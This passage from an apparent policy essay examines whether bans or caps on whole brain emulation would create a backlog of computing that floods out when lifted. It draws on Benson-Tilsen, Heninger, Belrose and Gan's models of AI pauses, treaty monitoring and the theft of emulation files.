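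Caps on emulations have similar loopholes. A cap of fifty copies allows fifty years of experience a year at human speed, but 250 if the emulations run five times as fast. A cap on total hours of experience would prevent this. Fifty copies running all year at human speed use 438,000 hours, but an owner could also use those hours to have 438,000 copies work for an hour each before deletion, as Shulman expects superorganisms to do. A regulator who objected to this would also have to limit how many copies are started. A data centre's operator can report chips and hours, but only the emulations' owner would have a record of every start.

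### How slowly a backlog can drain

A staged lifting turns a ban into a cap that rises on a schedule. Suppose a ten-year ban has raised the number of emulations that 1% of the world's chips could run from 50 to 1,600. The regulator begins by licensing fifty and lets the number double every six months. The chips keep improving too, so the backlog goes on growing while people use it up. If the ban lasted T years, computing capacity doubles every d years and the cap doubles every c years, then

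years to use up the backlog = T × c ÷ (d − c).

With capacity doubling every two years, the backlog lasts three years and four months, and by then about 5,100 emulations are running. If the cap doubles once a year, using up the backlog takes ten years, as long as the ban. If the cap doubles every two years, it never catches up with chip capacity. The number of emulations then grows as it would have after an early start, only ten years later, but the cap has to stay in force indefinitely.

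A government that bans brain emulation can still have the slow early years valued in the overhang argument if, after lifting the ban, it keeps part of the restriction for about as long again. It would have to do so when emulations were cheap, chips were widely available and employers could see how many more emulated workers they could run.

### Slowing the whole research path

In *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen objects to almost the whole path towards emulation, including the animal research that most of these designs would allow. He objects on safety grounds rather than welfare grounds, because he thinks the research would help other people build AI that wipes out humanity.

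He would welcome a finished human emulation, because it might make itself more intelligent and stop anyone from building such an AI. But he thinks an unfinished one, with between 5% and 95% of the problems solved, would be "quite bad", and a project that makes any progress is far more likely to end up in that range than to finish.

He argues that an emulation has to reproduce many separate things, such as the behaviour of single neurons and the slow changes by which they learn. Researchers can copy each of these partly and on its own, and some are much harder to measure than others. A project will therefore solve the easy ones and spend years stuck on the rest. Meanwhile, AI companies can use what the project has learned, and they are better at turning such findings into working systems. He mentions Flourish, a company that has apparently raised $500 million and has a neuroscientist who hopes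 to discover the brain's "core algorithm". He thinks AI safety research has already followed this pattern. Researchers who worked in public on ideas close to real AI sped up AI, while those who avoided such ideas learned too little to make it safe.

Machine learning makes the problem worse. When researchers can't measure part of a brain, they can train a network to fill the gap, but it is easier to train a network to perform well than to resemble a person. Benson-Tilsen imagines an emulation that behaves like a particular human for 30 seconds and then slowly becomes something else, because its learning rules aren't human.

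He rejects several ways to avoid the danger. A project kept secret until it produced a human emulation would probably leak. Copying a brain without understanding it, which Sandberg and Koene thought possible, wouldn't work in practice, because researchers would need to test small pieces and fill gaps. If they left out the slow changes in neurons, which he considers the most dangerous part, the emulation couldn't learn, and he doubts that a person who lasted one minute would be more useful than a language model.

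Byrnes agrees with him about projects that aim at a complete human emulation, but defends wiring diagrams. He thinks most of the brain's ability to learn comes from the cortex, which runs roughly the same algorithm throughout. Neuroscientists have published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, so AI companies would learn little from a complete wiring diagram that they couldn't already find out. The diagram could be much more useful for studying innate drives such as compassion, which Byrnes hopes to imitate in AI. Those drives depend on a few thousand distinct groups of neurons elsewhere in the brain, and laboratories characterise only about ten groups a year. Benson-Tilsen replies that somebody could take a published mouse brain and enlarge its cortex.

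Another reader argued that leaks hardly matter, because AI companies are improving their systems quickly without brain emulation. Benson-Tilsen answers that people want emulations for abilities that AI lacks, so a project close to success must already have put those abilities into a computer. But if AI matches people before anyone can emulate a human brain, as djbinder expects, there will be little left to leak. Emulations would be most valuable if governments halted AI first, and leaks would also matter most then, because emulation research would be a kind of AI research that the halt didn't cover.

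Someone who accepted Benson-Tilsen's argument would restrict research on neuron models, especially on learning rules, and perhaps leave scanning alone. A ban on running human emulations does almost the reverse, since it protects emulations but lets researchers finish the models. Restricting the research would prevent a sudden start when the restriction ended, because nobody would have a working emulation to copy. It would also delay emulation until there were more computers, as stalled research does.

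### Why nobody will hold back the chips

Spare computing grows under all these designs because people buy the chips for AI. To slow that growth, a government would have to restrict one of its largest industries to protect emulations that don't exist yet.

Nora Belrose observes in *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023) that most proposals to pause AI cover only software. She argues that hardware research is politically much harder to stop because the same chips are useful in consumer electronics, business and science.

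Fear of AI might eventually persuade governments to delay its development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) drafts a treaty, to be introduced in stages, that would postpone AI far more capable than people, potentially for decades. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends a scenario, called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to delay such AI until 2040. But pausing AI development doesn't by itself stop anyone from making chips. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026) objects that more and more companies and countries would amass dangerous amounts of computing power and software while the agreement lasted. Those computers could also run emulations.

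### What followed other bans and interruptions

If overhangs were common, other technologies should have jumped forward after interruptions. Jeffrey Heninger looked for such jumps in several hundred graphs for AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023). The graphs came from a database with 135 entries, most of which track a technology's cost and output, and from 21 case studies of technological progress. He looked for steady growth, then a pause, then growth fast enough to return to the old trend. When a graph had that shape, he checked whether something outside the technology had caused the pause and whether better inputs had driven the recovery. He also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed.

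He found no good example. The closest was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939 because of the war, and apart from a new record in 1947, it didn't properly resume until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could get them only after 1958. Once someone put one in a car, the record rose very quickly for two years, but it never quite reached the earlier trend and then stalled again.

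Progress in optical cables fits the expected pattern better, but it paused because the next generation needed three design changes at once, not because anybody had interrupted the work. Particle accelerators have a similar history, with each design running into diminishing returns until a new one replaced it.

Only two of Heninger's cases are bans that were later lifted. Americans drank less alcohol after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that production had suddenly become much cheaper, though Heninger couldn't find comparable cost figures. In 1974 the National Academy of Sciences temporarily halted experiments that combine DNA from different sources. Strict guidelines replaced the halt after a conference at Asilomar the next year. Regulators have since relaxed some of them, but the rules remain tighter than before 1974. Heninger also mentions nuclear power, where regulation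 reversed the fall in construction costs. Its advocates hope deregulation would make reactors about ten times cheaper, but they would have to become a million times cheaper to reach the costs that the 1960s trend would have produced by now.

Two lifted bans are too few to support a firm conclusion. If half of all such bans led to rapid catching up, two cases picked at random would include no example of it a quarter of the time. A possible counterexample, raised in a LessWrong discussion of the study, is the growth of the US navy between the world wars. The reply was that a navy's tonnage depends mostly on international tension, and that other great powers' navies didn't follow the same pattern.

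Heninger's explanations are more relevant to emulation than his count. He thinks temporary bans usually outlast their end dates, because the coalition that won the ban still exists, while the industry that opposed it has lost money and influence. Bans also drive away investors and students. That would probably happen to emulation too, which is a good reason to expect a smaller backlog of scans and neuron models.

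Heninger's remaining explanation doesn't apply to emulation. A ban on AI would slow chip development because AI companies buy so many chips, but a ban on emulation wouldn't, because emulation accounts for almost none of the market. Heninger points out that fast cars likewise account for almost none of the market for jet engines. Fast cars, the one case where he found some catching up, are therefore also the case most like emulation.

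### The dispute over pausing AI

Belrose expects a pause in AI to end in the kind of jump that Heninger couldn't find. The computing that a dollar buys on graphics chips doubled every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate, a dollar would buy 16 times as much after a ten-year pause and 256 times as much after twenty years. If the pause ended all at once, developers could use the whole improvement in their next models, leaving people little time to find and correct faults. A reader of AI Impacts suggested that AI might differ from Heninger's cases because most technologies depend on research on the technology itself, while AI may depend mainly on computing, which gets cheaper during a pause.

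Belrose thinks lifting a pause gradually would only partly help, since the hardware that developers could legally use would still improve faster than it would have without a pause. The same applies to lifting an emulation ban in stages. Under the schedule that doubles the number of emulations every six months, the number rises from 50 to 1,600 in two and a half years instead of ten. She also doubts that governments would keep to a careful schedule, because ending the pause would become a political fight with little connection to the state of the research.

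Defenders of a pause reply that chip makers plan for expected demand, so they would build less if AI companies stopped training larger models. How much less depends on what the pause covers, because companies that could still sell their existing models and improve their algorithms would want most of the chips anyway. Zach Stein-Perlman, in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* (2023), adds two points of disagreement: whether a laboratory would catch up after the limit ended or only return to its old rate of progress, and whether the limit would end gradually or through a sudden reversal or evasion.

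*Against "argument from overhang risk"* objects that people often don't say whether they think an overhang would make a pause harmful on balance or only less helpful than it first appears. The distinction matters for emulation too, because an overhang could cancel half of what a ban had achieved and still leave the ban worth having.

A pause might even reduce danger without anyone learning anything from it, according to the economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. In his model, part of the danger accumulates for every month that people use AI of a given ability. A year's pause adds a year with the current AI. But the developer then has more computing, so it passes through the later and more dangerous levels faster. For a pause at the start of an 18-month period of rapid progress,

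change in hazard = 0.028 while waiting − 0.201 saved afterwards = −0.173.

That lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%. A pause that begins after about 13 months raises it, because the AI in use during the pause is already dangerous. Gan took his main inputs from an illustrative scenario and assumes that progress at twice the speed is no more than twice as dangerous per month. If rapid progress is more dangerous than that, the risk could rise instead of falling, which is the usual fear about overhangs.

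This possible benefit doesn't apply to emulation. Extra computing might help a laboratory get through the faulty versions in fewer months, but the laboratory would still have to run them, and each might suffer. The risk would continue after a good version arrived, because every further copy would be another individual who might suffer.

AI and emulation overhangs also differ in what they release. More computing lets developers train AI with abilities that nobody has seen before, while it gives an emulation's owner more copies of the same person, and perhaps somewhat faster ones. But emulations could multiply sooner after a pause ends. An AI company first has to train its new model, which takes time and uses a great many chips, so inspectors might notice. If the neuron models are ready, a finished emulation only has to be copied, and the number running can multiply within days.

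Views also differ on how long a restriction would last. Heninger expects bans to outlive their end dates, while *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* predicts that a permanent AI pause would almost certainly collapse within years or decades. These predictions concern different kinds of restriction. A domestic rule can survive for decades because few people gain much by repealing it, but an agreement between rivals depends on each side's confidence in the other. A ban on emulation would probably last if AI did the same work more cheaply, but it would be much more fragile if emulations could win a war or double an economy in weeks.

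### One violator with a file

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that an agreement between two countries to pause AI weakens over time. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. Chips improve during the pause, so after two years it would need less than six. This leaves the other country less time to discover the cheating and respond, and makes the monitoring needed to deter it more expensive. In Gan's example, the agreement stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months. If monitoring cost half as much, that would extend to 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement would never be worth its cost.

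A cap on emulations could leave even less time to respond, because a violator who already has a working emulation has no research left to do in secret. Even if fifty licensed laboratories kept to the rules, one thief or government could start copies on every computer it controlled.

But the violator would still need the computers. In AI Futures Project's scenario, a secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, out of some 200 million worldwide in 2029. If each emulation needed 20,000, the project could run 25, or 800 if its hidden capacity grew 32-fold over ten years. That is enough to matter, but the number depends on how many chips escape the registry, so tracking chips limits a violator even after the file has leaked.

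A violator could ignore either a cap on human runs or a complete ban, but a cap also creates a supply of tested emulations to steal. If ten sites hold them and each has a 1% chance of theft every year, the chance of at least one theft in ten years is 63%, compared with about 10% for a single site. A government that wanted to allow some runs could therefore keep them all in one place, though this would hinder the research somewhat.

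Anyone who wanted a million illegal copies would need a use for them, and cheaper AI would eliminate most commercial uses. The remaining violators would mostly be people such as an interrogator with an emulation of one dissident. A cap on the number of copies wouldn't stop them, because one copy is within any cap. Stopping them would require controlling who holds the files and inspecting how owners treat even a single emulation.
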